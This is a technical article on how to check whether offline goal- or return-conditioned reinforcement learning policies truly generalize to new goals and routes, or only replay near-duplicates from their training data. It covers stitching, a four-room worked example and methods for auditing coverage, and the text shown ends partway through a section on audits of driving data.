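# Controlling for training-data coverage when claiming generalization to new goals and routes

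## Why success on a new goal may not show a new plan

In machine learning, a policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that picks an action given the current state of the world. An outcome-conditioned policy also takes as input the outcome its user wants, such as a place to reach or a total reward to collect. Researchers have built such policies for simulated robots, video games and mazes. They often train them offline, on a fixed set of recorded behaviour with no further trial and error, and then test them on goals that nobody was pursuing in the recordings. If a policy reaches those goals, it is natural to claim that it generalizes to new goals.

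A policy that reaches a new goal may well have planned a new route. But it could also have repeated a trip from its training data, since thousands of recordings can easily include one almost the same as the test trip. A success rate on new goals is weak evidence about how the policy succeeded until someone measures coverage, the extent to which the training data already contain what the test demands.

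### How the training works

The unit of data is the trajectory, one recorded sequence of states and actions, with rewards where the task has them. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, wrote down a single objective that covers most methods of this kind (the initials stand for reinforcement learning via supervised learning). Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \; \sum_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\omega \mid \tau_{t:H})} \big[ \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \omega) \big]$$

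Here D is the store of trajectories, H is the length of an episode, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t of trajectory τ, and ω is an outcome that occurred later in that trajectory. Training repeatedly picks a recorded trajectory, a moment in it and a later outcome, then adjusts the network to make the recorded action more probable given the state and that outcome. In the goal version, ω is a state drawn uniformly from the rest of the trajectory. In the reward version, it is the average reward over the rest of the episode. Emmons and colleagues used a simple network, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and the goal appended to the state, and it roughly matched far more complicated methods on most of their tasks.

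The other standard example is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which trains a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to predict the next action from a sequence of states, actions and returns-to-go. A return-to-go is the sum of the rewards still to come. At test time the user specifies a desired return, and after each step the program subtracts the reward just received. Later variants condition on demonstrations, future states or learned task descriptions, and *DT-JEPA* (2026) concludes from this work that the conditioning information is central to how well such policies generalize.

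In both procedures, the network learns which actions tended to come before which outcomes. Neither procedure compares two routes or checks that the recorded action was sensible.

### Where the goals come from

Recorded behaviour often has no goal attached, or the wrong one. Hindsight relabelling addresses this by treating any state a trajectory later reached as if it had been the goal. If a robot sets out for the kitchen but ends up in the hall, its trajectory still demonstrates how to get to the hall. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, trace the idea to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) applied it to deep reinforcement learning, replaying each episode with goals other than the one pursued. This is valid because the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them.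 Ghosh and colleagues went further by training the policy to imitate the relabelled trajectories directly.

The paper counts a relabelled trajectory as optimal only in the sense that the agent is at the goal when time runs out. It notes that this objective gives no incentive to take the shortest path. A long, wandering route that happens to end in the hall is therefore as good a training example for reaching the hall as a straight walk there.

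Relabelling can treat the state at any earlier step in a trajectory as the start and the state at any later step as the goal the policy has to reach, so a trajectory of T steps yields T(T−1)/2 start–goal pairs. Fifty steps give 1,225 pairs. One of the datasets that Emmons and colleagues used holds 50,000 steps of random movement in FourRooms, a simulated two-dimensional space with obstacles, in episodes of at most 50 steps. That is roughly 1,000 trajectories and 1.2 million pairs, though many pairs must be near copies of each other because random movement often doubles back. Their policy then reached 63% of test goals drawn uniformly at random. The recorded movement was not directed at any of these goals, so in one sense they were all new, but after relabelling most of them had probably served as training goals many times.

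Relabelling never produces a pair whose start lies in one trajectory and whose goal lies only in another. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that a state and a goal can each be common in the data and still never occur together, however much data the same sources supply. Supervised learning has guarantees for test cases drawn from the same distribution as the training cases, but these pairs fall outside that distribution.

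A formula from Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, makes the gap visible. They worked out what a return-conditioned policy converges to with unlimited data and a flexible enough network:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

β is the behaviour that generated the recordings and g is the desired return. So the policy is the old behaviour, re-weighted towards the actions that more often preceded the wanted result. An action that nobody ever took in state s keeps probability zero. The same algebra works if g is a goal state. Now suppose that no trajectory passed through s and later reached g. The denominator is then zero, and the formula gives no answer at all. A real network will still output some action, and that action depends on how the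 network happens to fill the gaps between its training examples. A success there would be the interesting kind, and the training objective offers no reason to expect one.

### Three explanations of the same success

A policy that reaches a supposedly new goal may be replaying its training data. This can happen when the data contain a near-duplicate, meaning a trajectory that would solve the trial if replayed with little or no change. Some evidence suggests that outcome-conditioned policies do this often. Emmons and colleagues trained a reward-conditioned policy for a simulated walker on mediocre and expert data, then requested a range of returns. The policy's performance matched one of the two sources and never fell between them. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, while a target of 110 produced about 105. They concluded that the policy was in effect "mimicking a subset of the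 demonstrations".

Chen and colleagues raised the same suspicion about their own model, the Decision Transformer, and compared it with plain imitation of the best-scoring part of the data. On their simulated-robot tasks, imitating the top 10% scored 56.7 on average and the Decision Transformer scored 56.1. On Atari games with little training data, the Decision Transformer did much better on some games (267.5 on Breakout, against 138.9 for the best of the imitation runs), which they attributed to its learning from the low-scoring trajectories as well. The similar robot scores don't prove that the two methods behave the same way, but they give no reason to credit the Decision Transformer with more than imitation on those tasks.

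Another explanation is that the policy joined familiar parts, following a piece of one trajectory to a place where another passed and then continuing along the second. This is usually called stitching. Ghugare and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can get from an airport to a particular sight without remembering any such trip, because she knows the way to the taxi stand and taxis go everywhere. Stitching is a real form of generalization, since it solves a start–goal pair that no recording connects, but it needn't involve foresight. A policy that leaves the first room by the usual door, for whatever reason, may reach a state from which the data contain many trips to the goal.

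The remaining possibility is that the policy computed a route at test time, using some representation of which states lead to which others. Some systems, such as the Trajectory Transformer, do this explicitly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues exclude this relative of the Decision Transformer from their analysis because it plans in a learned model before acting. RvS and the Decision Transformer as normally run have no such planning step. Their networks might still compute a route internally, but a success rate alone can't show whether they do.

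A policy can succeed in more than one way on the same test, and Chen and colleagues separated two of these ways when they introduced the Decision Transformer. Their toy problem was to find the shortest path on a fixed graph of 20 nodes. They trained the model on 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, and it generated paths close to the shortest possible. Their appendix gives two reasons. Sometimes the training data already contained the desired path as a segment of a random walk, and the model generated that segment. In other cases the path was original and combined segments of different walks. Original paths made up 15.8% of those generated, so if these two cases account for all the paths, about 84% were already in the data. The 15.8% figure shows only that those paths were missing from the data as a whole, not whether the policy worked out each path in advance or drifted from one familiar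 segment onto another.

### Why the difference matters

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a system plans a new route or replays one from its training data. If a delivery robot will only make trips that are in its logs, its owner only needs it to replay them.

The claim that a model pursues goals flexibly is a prediction about situations outside the test, and the three explanations lead to different predictions. If a door on the usual route is locked, a policy that replays stored trips should walk up to the door and get stuck, unless it has also stored a trip by another route. A policy that joins parts of recorded trips should manage if some of those parts form a detour and it has a way of getting onto them. A policy that computes routes should find the detour whenever its information about the building includes the lock. On the original test, with the door open, all three could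 get the same score.

Mistaking training-data coverage for generalization can also misdirect research. D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline learning, includes mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal. Its designers meant these tasks to test whether an algorithm can combine pieces of different trajectories. Methods based on dynamic programming were expected to do best, because they work out the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it and so pass information from one trajectory to another. But the goal-conditioned policy of Emmons and colleagues, which has no such mechanism, averaged 53.5 points out of 100, slightly ahead of the best dynamic-programming method at 50.6. They called the result surprising and speculated that the spatial information in a goal helps a policy to generalize. Ghugare and colleagues later found that most of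 the state-goal pairs used in testing were already in the training data, and offered this as a simpler explanation. The original results contained a hint of this, since a policy that only imitated the successful trajectories, with no goal input, scored 41.4.

### An example to work with

A small invented case makes the problem easier to handle. Nobody has run this experiment, and its numbers are purely illustrative.

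A building has four rooms in a square, with A and B at the top, C below A, and D below B. Each pair of neighbouring rooms is connected by a door, so the rooms form a ring. A team uses hindsight relabelling to train a goal-conditioned policy on 1,000 recorded trajectories. Each trajectory stays within two neighbouring rooms, and the recordings include trips in both directions.

| Rooms visited | Door between them | Training trajectories |
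|---|---|---|
| A and B | A–B | 400 |
| B and D | B–D | 400 |
| D and C | D–C | 200 |
| A and C | A–C | 0 |

The A–C door is open and works like the others, but no recorded trajectory goes through it.

The team tests the policy with ten trials for each of the sixteen ordered pairs of rooms, or 160 trials in total. A to B and B to A count as separate pairs, and some pairs start and end in the same room. In each trial, the policy starts at some point in the first room and has to reach a given point in the second. It succeeds in 120 trials, or 75%, and the team claims that the policy generalizes to new goals.

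The exact points may be new, but the 160 trials differ in what they require. Going from one corner of A to another is quite different from going from A to C, where the direct route leads through a door the policy has never used and the only alternative in the data runs through B and D and was recorded in pieces. The team reports one success rate of 75% for all the trials, so we can't tell whether the 120 successes came from repeating old trips, assembling some trips from parts, or being able to find a way around the building.

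## Choosing the kind of novelty the claim needs

The team's claim that its policy generalizes to new goals is hard to test as it stands, because a goal can be new in several ways. It could be, for example, a new spot in room B, a room that no recording reaches from the trial's starting room, or a room behind a door installed last week. A policy could reach the new spot in B and fail on the other two kinds of goal, so the team has to decide which kind of novelty its claim is about.

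The table below lists kinds of novelty, roughly from the mildest to the most demanding. The training support is the set of states that occur in the training data. The last column gives the strongest claim that a success can support, provided the policy used the goal it received.

| What is new | Example in the four-room building | Strongest claim a success supports |
|---|---|---|
| The start–goal pair, drawn by the same process as the training pairs | From a new spot in A to a new spot in B | The policy did more than memorize exact pairs |
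| The connection: no single trajectory links the pair, but two trajectories meet at a shared waypoint | From A to D, when a trip from A and a trip to D pass the same spot in B | The policy can switch from one recorded trip to another where they meet |
| The connection, with no shared waypoint | From A to D, when trips from A and trips to D use different parts of B | The policy can bridge a gap between recorded trips |
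| A start or goal outside the training support | To a cupboard in D that no recording entered | The policy copes with unfamiliar states of that sort |
| The map or the dynamics | Any trip after a builder has moved a wall or waxed the floor | The policy copes with that sort of change |

As with the Decision Transformer's original paths, none of these successes shows by itself that the policy worked out its route in advance.

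Sorting the team's 160 trials by room already helps. In 100 of them, the start and goal lie in the same room or in two rooms that a single recording connects. Another 40 run between A and D or between B and C, which the recordings connect only in two parts. The last 20 run between A and C, which takes either three parts or the unused door. At most 100 of the policy's 120 successes came from the first group, so between 20 and 60 came on pairs of rooms that no single recording connects.

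### New pairs of a familiar kind

The easiest test samples start–goal pairs the same way as the training pairs and excludes any pair already in the data. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, call this regime "no stitching" because the data contain complete trips between similar starts and goals. A policy that passes may therefore have followed a near-duplicate of a training trip from start to goal.

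*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about game levels that a program generates from random seeds. If training uses the whole range of levels except for some held-out seeds, a good score on those seeds shows little more than that the policy hasn't memorized its training levels. This test is too weak to support a claim about new routes, but the survey still recommends it as the standard for reinforcement learning in general, because researchers had usually tested policies in the same environment they trained them in.

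### Pairs that no trajectory connects

A harder test uses training data with no trajectory from the start to the goal. In exact stitching, as Bortkiewicz and colleagues define it, the data contain one trajectory from the start to some waypoint and another from that waypoint to the goal. In generalized stitching, some trajectories leave the start and others reach the goal, but they share no waypoint, so the policy has to treat two different states as similar enough to switch from one trajectory to the other.

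Whether two trajectories share a waypoint depends on how finely the tester describes states. If a state is just a room, every trip from A to B meets every trip from B to D, but if it is an exact position, those trips may never meet. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which rarely does. They argue that trajectories in almost all realistic tasks are like the fly's. Anyone who claims exact stitching should therefore state the resolution at which the trips meet.

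Their benchmark gets around this with a small grid, on which an agent picks up boxes and carries them to target squares. Because the states are discrete, a program can check whether the agent has been in exactly the same state before. Three boxes on a four-by-four grid give 560 arrangements. The benchmark has two main tasks:

- In Quarters, the training episodes move all the boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent quarter. The test asks for a move to the diagonally opposite quarter, which the agent can make in two familiar stages. This is exact stitching.
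- In Few-to-Many, each training episode begins with some boxes already on targets, while the test begins with none there. Bortkiewicz and colleagues class this as generalized stitching, because no training episode started with every box out of place.

The label on Few-to-Many may not be right that training and test share no waypoints. The target squares are part of the goal, not the state, so a shared waypoint often seems to exist. Suppose the boxes are on squares 1, 2 and 3 and the targets are 4, 5 and 6. Moving the boxes to 1, 4 and 7 is a possible training task, since the box on 1 is already in place. Moving them from 1, 4 and 7 to 4, 5 and 6 is another, since the box on 4 is already in place. The arrangement 1, 4, 7 is then a waypoint for the test. It is safer to look for shared waypoints in the data than to infer their absence from the task's design.

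### A definition of the gap

Researchers have also used the word "stitching" for several different abilities. Ghugare and colleagues separate three: picking out a short path that is rare in the data, evaluating and improving policies other than those that collected the data, and finding paths between states that never occur in the same trajectory. They formally define the last, which they call combinatorial generalization.

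Suppose that several policies collected the data, each with its own purpose h, such as a goal or an instruction, and that the recordings leave h out. Write β_h for the collector with purpose h. Imitating all the recordings together, with no goal as input, gives the behaviour-cloned policy β:

$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_h \beta_h(a \mid s)\, p(h \mid s)$$

Here p(h | s) is the probability that collector h produced the trajectory, given that it has reached state s. β visits each state as often as the collectors do combined, but its trajectories can differ from theirs. A collector keeps one purpose for a whole trajectory, whereas β in effect draws a new one at every step, so it can start on one collector's trajectory and finish on another's.

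Combinatorial generalization is the difference between a goal-conditioned policy's performance on pairs drawn from β and its performance on pairs drawn from the separate collectors:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_+^{\beta}(s),\; g \sim p_+^{\beta}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[f(s,g)\big]}_{\text{test performance}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{h \sim p(h),\; s \sim p_+^{\beta_h}(s),\; g \sim p_+^{\beta_h}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[f(s,g)\big]}_{\text{training performance}}$$

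In this formula, f(s, g) is the policy's performance at getting from s to g, such as its success rate. The symbol p₊ is the distribution of states a policy visits, with a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later steps less weight. A result near zero means the policy does about as well on recombined pairs as on training pairs, and a negative result means it does worse.

The two distributions of pairs can differ even though β visits the same states as the collectors. Ghugare and colleagues show this with a world of five states. One collector always travels from state 2 through 3 to 5, and the other always from 1 through 3 to 4. They collect equal amounts of data, and a trajectory that reaches 4 or 5 stays there.

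Neither collector ever goes from 2 to 4. The pair (2, 4) therefore has probability zero in training, and a billion more trajectories from the same collectors would leave it at zero. Now follow β from state 2. It moves to 3, where half of the recorded actions lead to 4 and half lead to 5, so it ends up in 4 half of the time. With the discounting, the probability of the pair under β is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} \times (1-\gamma)\left(\frac{\gamma^2}{2} + \frac{\gamma^3}{2} + \dots\right) = \frac{\gamma^2(1-\gamma)}{4}$$

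The first factor is there because β starts in state 2 half of the time and never returns to it. (The published proof ends with (1−γ)²/4, which doesn't follow from its own sum. Both values are above zero, which is all that the argument needs.)

The definition also has a weakness as a test score. In the example, trips under β run from 1 or 2 to 4 or 5, and all four combinations are equally likely. Two of them, (1, 4) and (2, 5), are training pairs, so a policy that solved every training pair and no new one would still succeed on half of these trips. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition as two separate success rates, but its recombined set can also include pairs that a single collector connects. A tester should therefore report results for the never-connected pairs separately. The success rate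 matters as well as the gap, since a policy that moves at random may fail equally on both sets and so have a gap of zero.

The number of joins matters too. Ghugare and colleagues describe a series of policies that switch collectors once per trajectory, twice, and so on up to every step. Each extra switch can bring more goals within reach and never removes any. In the building, a trip from A to D needs one switch, and a trip from A to C by way of B and D needs two. A trip through a maze can need many more. Lawson and colleagues train on trips of at most four maze cells and test on trips as long as the full width of the maze.

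### Every step recorded, but not the whole trip

Researchers may count transitions, the single steps from one state to the next, to show that the data cover a task. In the five-state world, this count suggests good coverage because the data contain the steps from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4, even though the trip from 2 to 4 is missing.

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives an even smaller example, in which the desired outcome is a total reward. There are three states in a row, and an episode lasts two steps. At each step, the agent can take action a₁, which earns nothing, or a₂, which earns one point. Both actions move it forward.

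| | Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | a₁ | a₂ | 1 |
| Recorded | a₂ | a₁ | 1 |
| Best, never recorded | a₂ | a₂ | 2 |

Both actions occur in both of the states where the agent has a choice, so state–action coverage is complete. Yet a Decision Transformer given a request for two points won't reliably collect them. Zhou and colleagues assume that, given an unfamiliar request, the model mixes what it learned from recorded sequences ending in the same state. In state 1 the only recorded request is for one point, and a₁ and a₂ follow it equally often. The model therefore picks a₁ half the time and, when it does, has lost a point before the second step. This result depends on the assumption, because a network that extrapolated correctly from one point to two could do better.

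They also give a proof that doesn't rely on it, for policies that see only the current state and the desired return. They construct two worlds with different rewards whose recordings break down into the same training examples of state, return-to-go and action. The best first action is left in one world and right in the other. A learning procedure that receives identical examples must produce the same policy for both worlds, so in at least one of them that policy loses half a point or more on average. In both worlds, the data cover every action in every state.

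In the three-state example, every trajectory passes through the same places in the same order, so the data contain the route but lack a sequence of actions. Zhou and colleagues also built a maze in which the route is missing from the data. Some recordings go from the start S to the goal G by a detour through A and B, and others go only from S to M. No recording contains the whole of the best route, from S through M to G.

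The four-room building has the same gap. Its recordings cover six of the eight possible door crossings, counting each direction separately, but contain no route through three rooms. A report that "the data cover most of the building" would be true of the door crossings but would not show whether the policy had seen a trip from A to D.

### Closed and open tests

A test that withholds a connection can also introduce a second difficulty by accident. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test closed if every solution can stay within the training support, and open if good solutions are likely to leave it.

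Few-to-Many is closed, because any arrangement of boxes that comes up during a test could also come up in training. Quarters is open. In training, the agent moves boxes between two adjacent quarters, so no task requires boxes in two diagonally opposite quarters at once. In the diagonal test, the agent may carry one box to the final quarter while others are still in the starting quarter. This arrangement is unfamiliar, even though moving the boxes one at a time may be a sensible way to do the task.

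If the agent fails an open test, it may be unable to combine the two moves it learned, or it may combine them but respond badly to an arrangement it has never met. A low score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A success is easier to interpret when the log shows that the run left the training support, because the policy must have handled both difficulties. For failures, it helps to record where each run first left the support, since unfamiliar states can't explain a run that went wrong before that point.

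Whether a test is open depends on the data as well as the task. Quarters would become effectively closed if the training episodes covered nearly every relevant arrangement. With limited data, even a small deviation can take a good policy outside the support. In the building, the trip from A to C is open because the shortest route goes through a doorway that no recording contains. Nothing in the recordings depends on that door being unlocked, so the team could close the test by locking it, which would leave the familiar route through B and D.

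### New places, maps and dynamics

A policy can't handle a start or goal outside the training support just by recombining recordings. Hindsight relabelling takes its goals from recorded states, so the policy has never received the cupboard in D as a goal, and its response depends on how the network extends what it learned about nearby spots. From an unfamiliar start, the difficulty is getting back to states covered by the training data. If a trial changes both the start and the goal, the tester won't know which change caused a failure.

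*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes changes to the environment itself in terms of a context, which is whatever defines one version of the environment and stays fixed during an episode, such as the seed of a level or the strength of gravity. In its example, training varies friction and gravity between 0.5 and 1, one at a time, with the other fixed at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 is inside the training range. With both at 0.5, each value appeared in training but the combination did not. Friction of 0.2 is outside the training range. Only success at values like 0.2 supports a claim about conditions beyond that range, and according to the survey, there is no reason to expect such success from standard methods.

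It also matters whether the policy can observe the change. A wasted walk to a door with an invisible lock shouldn't count against it.

The survey ranks tests like these only in a partial order of difficulty, and the kinds of novelty in the building should be ranked just as cautiously. A trip with ten joins through familiar rooms may well be harder than one between A and B over a slightly slippery floor, so a team that reports success on the slippery floor still has to test the joins.

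## Searching the training data for near-duplicates

Sorting the team's 160 trials by room was easy because the building has only four rooms and the team knew which rooms each recording visited. Most datasets have no such labels. A collection of robot runs may hold a million steps of positions, joint angles or camera images, and the tester has to search it for trips that resemble the test trips. This search, called a coverage audit, has to come before any claim about how the policy did on new trials, because it determines which trials count as new.

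### The basic search

A trial asks the policy to get from a start s to a goal g. The audit looks for a training trajectory that passes close to s and later passes close to g. The order matters because a trajectory from g to s shows only the way back. The procedure below finds the closest match for each trial, given a distance d between states and a tolerance for what counts as close.

```
for each test trial (s, g):
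    best_gap = infinity
    for each training trajectory x[0], x[1], ..., x[T]:
        start_gap = infinity
        for j = 0 to T:
            if d(x[j], s) < start_gap:
                start_gap = d(x[j], s)
                i = j
            gap = max(start_gap, d(x[j], g))
            if gap < best_gap:
                best_gap = gap
                match = steps i to j of this trajectory
    record best_gap, the match, its length in steps,
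           and its direction of travel at the start
    covered = (best_gap <= tolerance)
report the share of trials that are covered
```

The recorded gap is the smallest tolerance at which the trial counts as covered. Suppose the best recording passes 30 cm from the start and later 40 cm from the goal. Its gap is 40 cm, the larger of the two distances, so the trial is covered at a tolerance of 50 cm but not at 35 cm. A tester who stores the gaps can work out coverage at any tolerance without searching again, and readers can see how much the result depends on the tolerance chosen.

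A match that wanders for 900 steps before reaching the goal is little help in a trial that ends after 100. It may still be the closest match, even when a slightly less close recording goes straight to the goal. If the trial has a time limit, a second pass should look for the shortest match within the tolerance.

Direction of travel matters when the policy can't easily turn round. In an audit of driving data, *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) counted a place as visited only if a training drive had passed within 5 metres of it in the same direction.

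### What counts as close

The simplest distance measure uses only position, which is often enough for a maze, but straight-line distance ignores walls. For example, a trial might start in room C, beside the wall shared with room A, and end in room B. A recording that runs along the other side of that wall and on into B may pass 30 cm from the start, so the search would count the trial as covered even though no recording connects C with B. Measuring distance along paths the robot can take avoids this.

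The full state includes velocities, joint angles and whatever else the simulator tracks. Comparing full states requires putting metres, radians and speeds on one scale, and a walking robot standing in exactly the right place may count as far away because its legs are in a different pose. Ghugare and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they grouped similar maze states for a training method described later. In some mazes, they got better results by grouping states by horizontal position alone than by the full state.

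For camera images, testers usually need an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from each image so that similar scenes get similar numbers. *SCIZOR* (2025), a method for removing redundant robot recordings, embeds images and actions together, because two clips can look alike while the robot does different things in them. Using an embedding from the policy under test is risky for the main audit, because if the policy's network gives two different rooms nearly the same numbers, the search will treat them as duplicates.

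### Comparing whole routes

A match at both ends shows that the data connect s and g, but perhaps by another route. If the claim is about a new route, the tester also needs a reference solution for the trial, such as the shortest path from a planner, and a way to compare it with each matched recording. (The same distances can later compare the policy's own path with the data.)

One option is to compare the paths step by step. *OSCAR* (2026), which trains a video model on robot and human recordings, first groups clips that look alike and then computes the root-mean-square difference between their actions at each step. A step-by-step comparison can make two paths along the same route look different if their timing differs. Suppose one robot moves along a corridor through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres, and another pauses at the start and moves through 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Over the first four steps,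 the differences are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the root-mean-square difference is √(3/4), or about 0.87 metres, even though both robots took the same route.

Dynamic time warping removes most of this problem by letting one step of a path match several steps of the other. An alignment W is a list of matched pairs of steps. It includes every step of both paths at least once, begins by matching the two first steps, ends by matching the two last steps and never goes backwards on either path. The distance is the smallest total over all alignments:

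$$\mathrm{DTW}(P,Q) = \min_{W} \sum_{(i,j)\in W} d(p_i, q_j)$$

In the corridor, both of the second robot's zeros match the first robot's zero, and the distance is 0.

The Fréchet distance, in its version for recorded points, uses the same alignments but keeps only the largest separation:

$$F(P,Q) = \min_{W} \max_{(i,j)\in W} d(p_i, q_j)$$

The Fréchet distance between two paths is often described as the length of the shortest leash that lets a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, with neither allowed to go back.

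The two can rank the same recordings differently. In this example, the reference path is a straight line through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), in metres.

| Recording | Positions | Time-warping distance | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs alongside | (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (2, 0.5), (3, 0.5) | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 0.5 |
| Makes one detour | (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 0), (3, 0) | 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 2 |

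Time warping gives both recordings a distance of 2, while the Fréchet distance is larger for the one with the detour. The Fréchet distance is therefore the better choice where one deviation could mean a different doorway. Time warping is better for noisy recordings, because a single bad position reading can determine the Fréchet distance. Time-warping totals grow with the length of the path, so it helps to divide them by the number of matched steps. Neither distance accounts for walls, so in a building it may be simpler to list the doors each path goes through.

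How different two recordings must be to count as distinct depends on the claim. *OSCAR* keeps clips from the same scene if their trajectories differ substantially. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), a collection of simulated robot tasks, treats demonstrations as duplicates even if they differ in execution trajectory or in the starting poses of the objects. That makes sense for counting distinct tasks, but in an audit of routes it would merge recordings that the tester wants to tell apart.

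### Setting the tolerance by replay

The measured coverage depends heavily on the tolerance. In image collections, *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that identical images shared by training and test data tended to stay below 3%, while near-identical images reached 7%. To choose a tolerance for a policy, the tester can put the simulated robot at s, replay the actions from the matched recording and check whether the robot reaches g.

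Geometry gives a first guess at the tolerance for matching starts and goals. Suppose each action moves the robot by a fixed amount, with no obstacles nearby. If the robot starts 30 cm from the recorded start and repeats the recorded moves, its whole path shifts by 30 cm. If the recording also ended 40 cm from g, the replay could finish as much as 70 cm from g. Under these conditions, the replay is guaranteed to succeed if each of the two distances is within half the success radius. In D4RL's Maze2D tasks, *Diffusion Forcing* (2024) gives the radius around the goal as 0.5, so the tolerance would be 0.25.

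Real dynamics are less tidy, so the tester should replay matches with a range of gaps and find the largest gap at which replay still works reliably. The tester should do this before anyone looks at the policy's scores, since a tester who has seen them could pick the gap that makes the policy look best. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025) describes a related check in its data collection. When a layout or action sequence had already occurred in its printer-installation task, the procedure moved or removed objects with set probabilities and reran the old actions to see the outcome.

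A failed replay doesn't prove that a trial is new. Walking robots are unstable, so a tiny difference in starting leg position can make the robot fall a few steps later. A policy trained on the same recording might need only small corrections to complete the trip. For such robots, a fairer test is to replay the robot's recorded positions as waypoints and let a low-level controller choose the leg movements.

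Replay also removes false matches, which can be common. In another field, *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents* (2026) compared its training data with eight test sets containing 2,371 images. An automatic search flagged 51 possible near-duplicates, and all 51 proved false on manual review. An audit that reports only flagged matches can therefore overstate coverage, so it should also report how many were confirmed.

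### Rotated, mirrored and reversed copies

A recording may contain a rotated version of a trial's solution. If the four rooms and their doors are all alike, rotating a recorded trip from B to A a quarter turn anticlockwise gives the trip from A to C, even though no recording contains that trip.

Whether this counts as coverage depends on the policy's inputs. A policy that receives images from its own camera and the direction and distance to the goal might be unable to distinguish the two trips. If it receives map coordinates instead, the trips have different inputs and require different actions. In either case, training on rotated copies of the data, or building a network that treats rotated inputs alike, makes the trip from A to C familiar.

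The tester can look for rotated, mirrored or reversed near-duplicates by running the search again on transformed copies of the recordings and reporting that coverage separately. A flat square plan has eight versions, four rotations and their mirror images. The actions have to be transformed too. For example, mirroring a walking robot means swapping its left and right legs. Reversal needs the most care. A ball that moves by fixed steps can retrace its path by reversing each step, but a car can't simply drive a recorded corner backwards, and a route through a one-way door can't be reversed at all.

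### Searching large datasets

The basic search needs 320 million distance calculations for a million recorded states and 160 trials, which is a small job for an ordinary computer if the states are positions. Comparing routes takes more computation. Time warping fills in a table with one cell for each pair of steps, one from each path, so two paths of 1,000 steps need a million cells. Comparing 160 reference paths with 1,000 recordings of that length needs 160 billion.

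The usual remedy is to run a fast search first, then run the slower comparison only on the candidates it finds. *OSCAR* does this by searching for visual similarity and then comparing actions. For positions, the search can use a grid over the map as its index. For embeddings, approximate nearest-neighbour search is much faster than checking everything, but it can miss matches, and each missed match causes a familiar trial to be counted as new. To estimate how often the search misses matches, the tester can plant known near-duplicates in the data, such as real test trips with slightly shifted positions, and count how many it finds.

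### The D4RL mazes

The maze tasks in *D4RL* show how a benchmark can accidentally test familiar trips. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) designed them to test stitching. In Maze2D, a ball has to reach a fixed goal. AntMaze replaces the ball with a four-legged robot, which is harder to control.

The way Fu and colleagues collected their data made unfamiliar connections unlikely. In Maze2D, a program picked a random goal, planned a series of waypoints and steered the ball along them. When the ball arrived, the program picked another goal. In AntMaze, a trained walking policy followed waypoints from the same planner. For the "diverse" datasets, they recorded trips between random starts and goals. For the "play" datasets, they chose the starts and goals by hand, and the goals didn't necessarily include the test goal.

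Random trips can cover most start-goal pairs in a small maze. In a hypothetical maze with 25 cells, the data hold 1,000 trips, each with a random start cell and a random goal cell. The chance that no trip has a particular start and goal is (624/625)^1000, or about 20%. So about 80% of all pairs are the endpoints of some recorded trip, and many of the rest lie along a longer one.

Ghugare and colleagues mapped where D4RL's collectors travelled. On their map, a collector starts in one region and heads for one of several goal regions, and the tests draw starts and goals from similar regions. This is the basis for their finding that most test pairs were already in the training distribution. They don't report a percentage at a stated tolerance, and the map shows the collectors' regions, not the recorded trajectories. The map also differs from Fu and colleagues' account of the "diverse" data, where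 starts are random. But random starts across the whole maze would also cover the test's starting region, so the finding is plausible on either account.

The tests also include very few different trips. *OGBench* (2024), a newer benchmark for goal-conditioned learning, notes that AntMaze uses a single fixed start–goal pair and that its datasets are tailored to that task. One good match in the training data therefore covers the entire test, however many times researchers run it. Ghugare and colleagues responded by collecting new data with separate travel regions. *OGBench*'s "Stitch" datasets limit each recorded trip to four maze blocks, while test trips can span 30, according to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025).

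### Audits of driving and robot data

Unlike the D4RL finding, the driving audit by Poh and colleagues shows how much coverage raised the scores. The audit tested systems that plan a car's path in recorded scenes, and it measured coverage by place rather than by start–goal pair. In NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues divided the data again so that training and test scenes came from different areas, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. They trained each model once on the original training set and once on the new one, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on.

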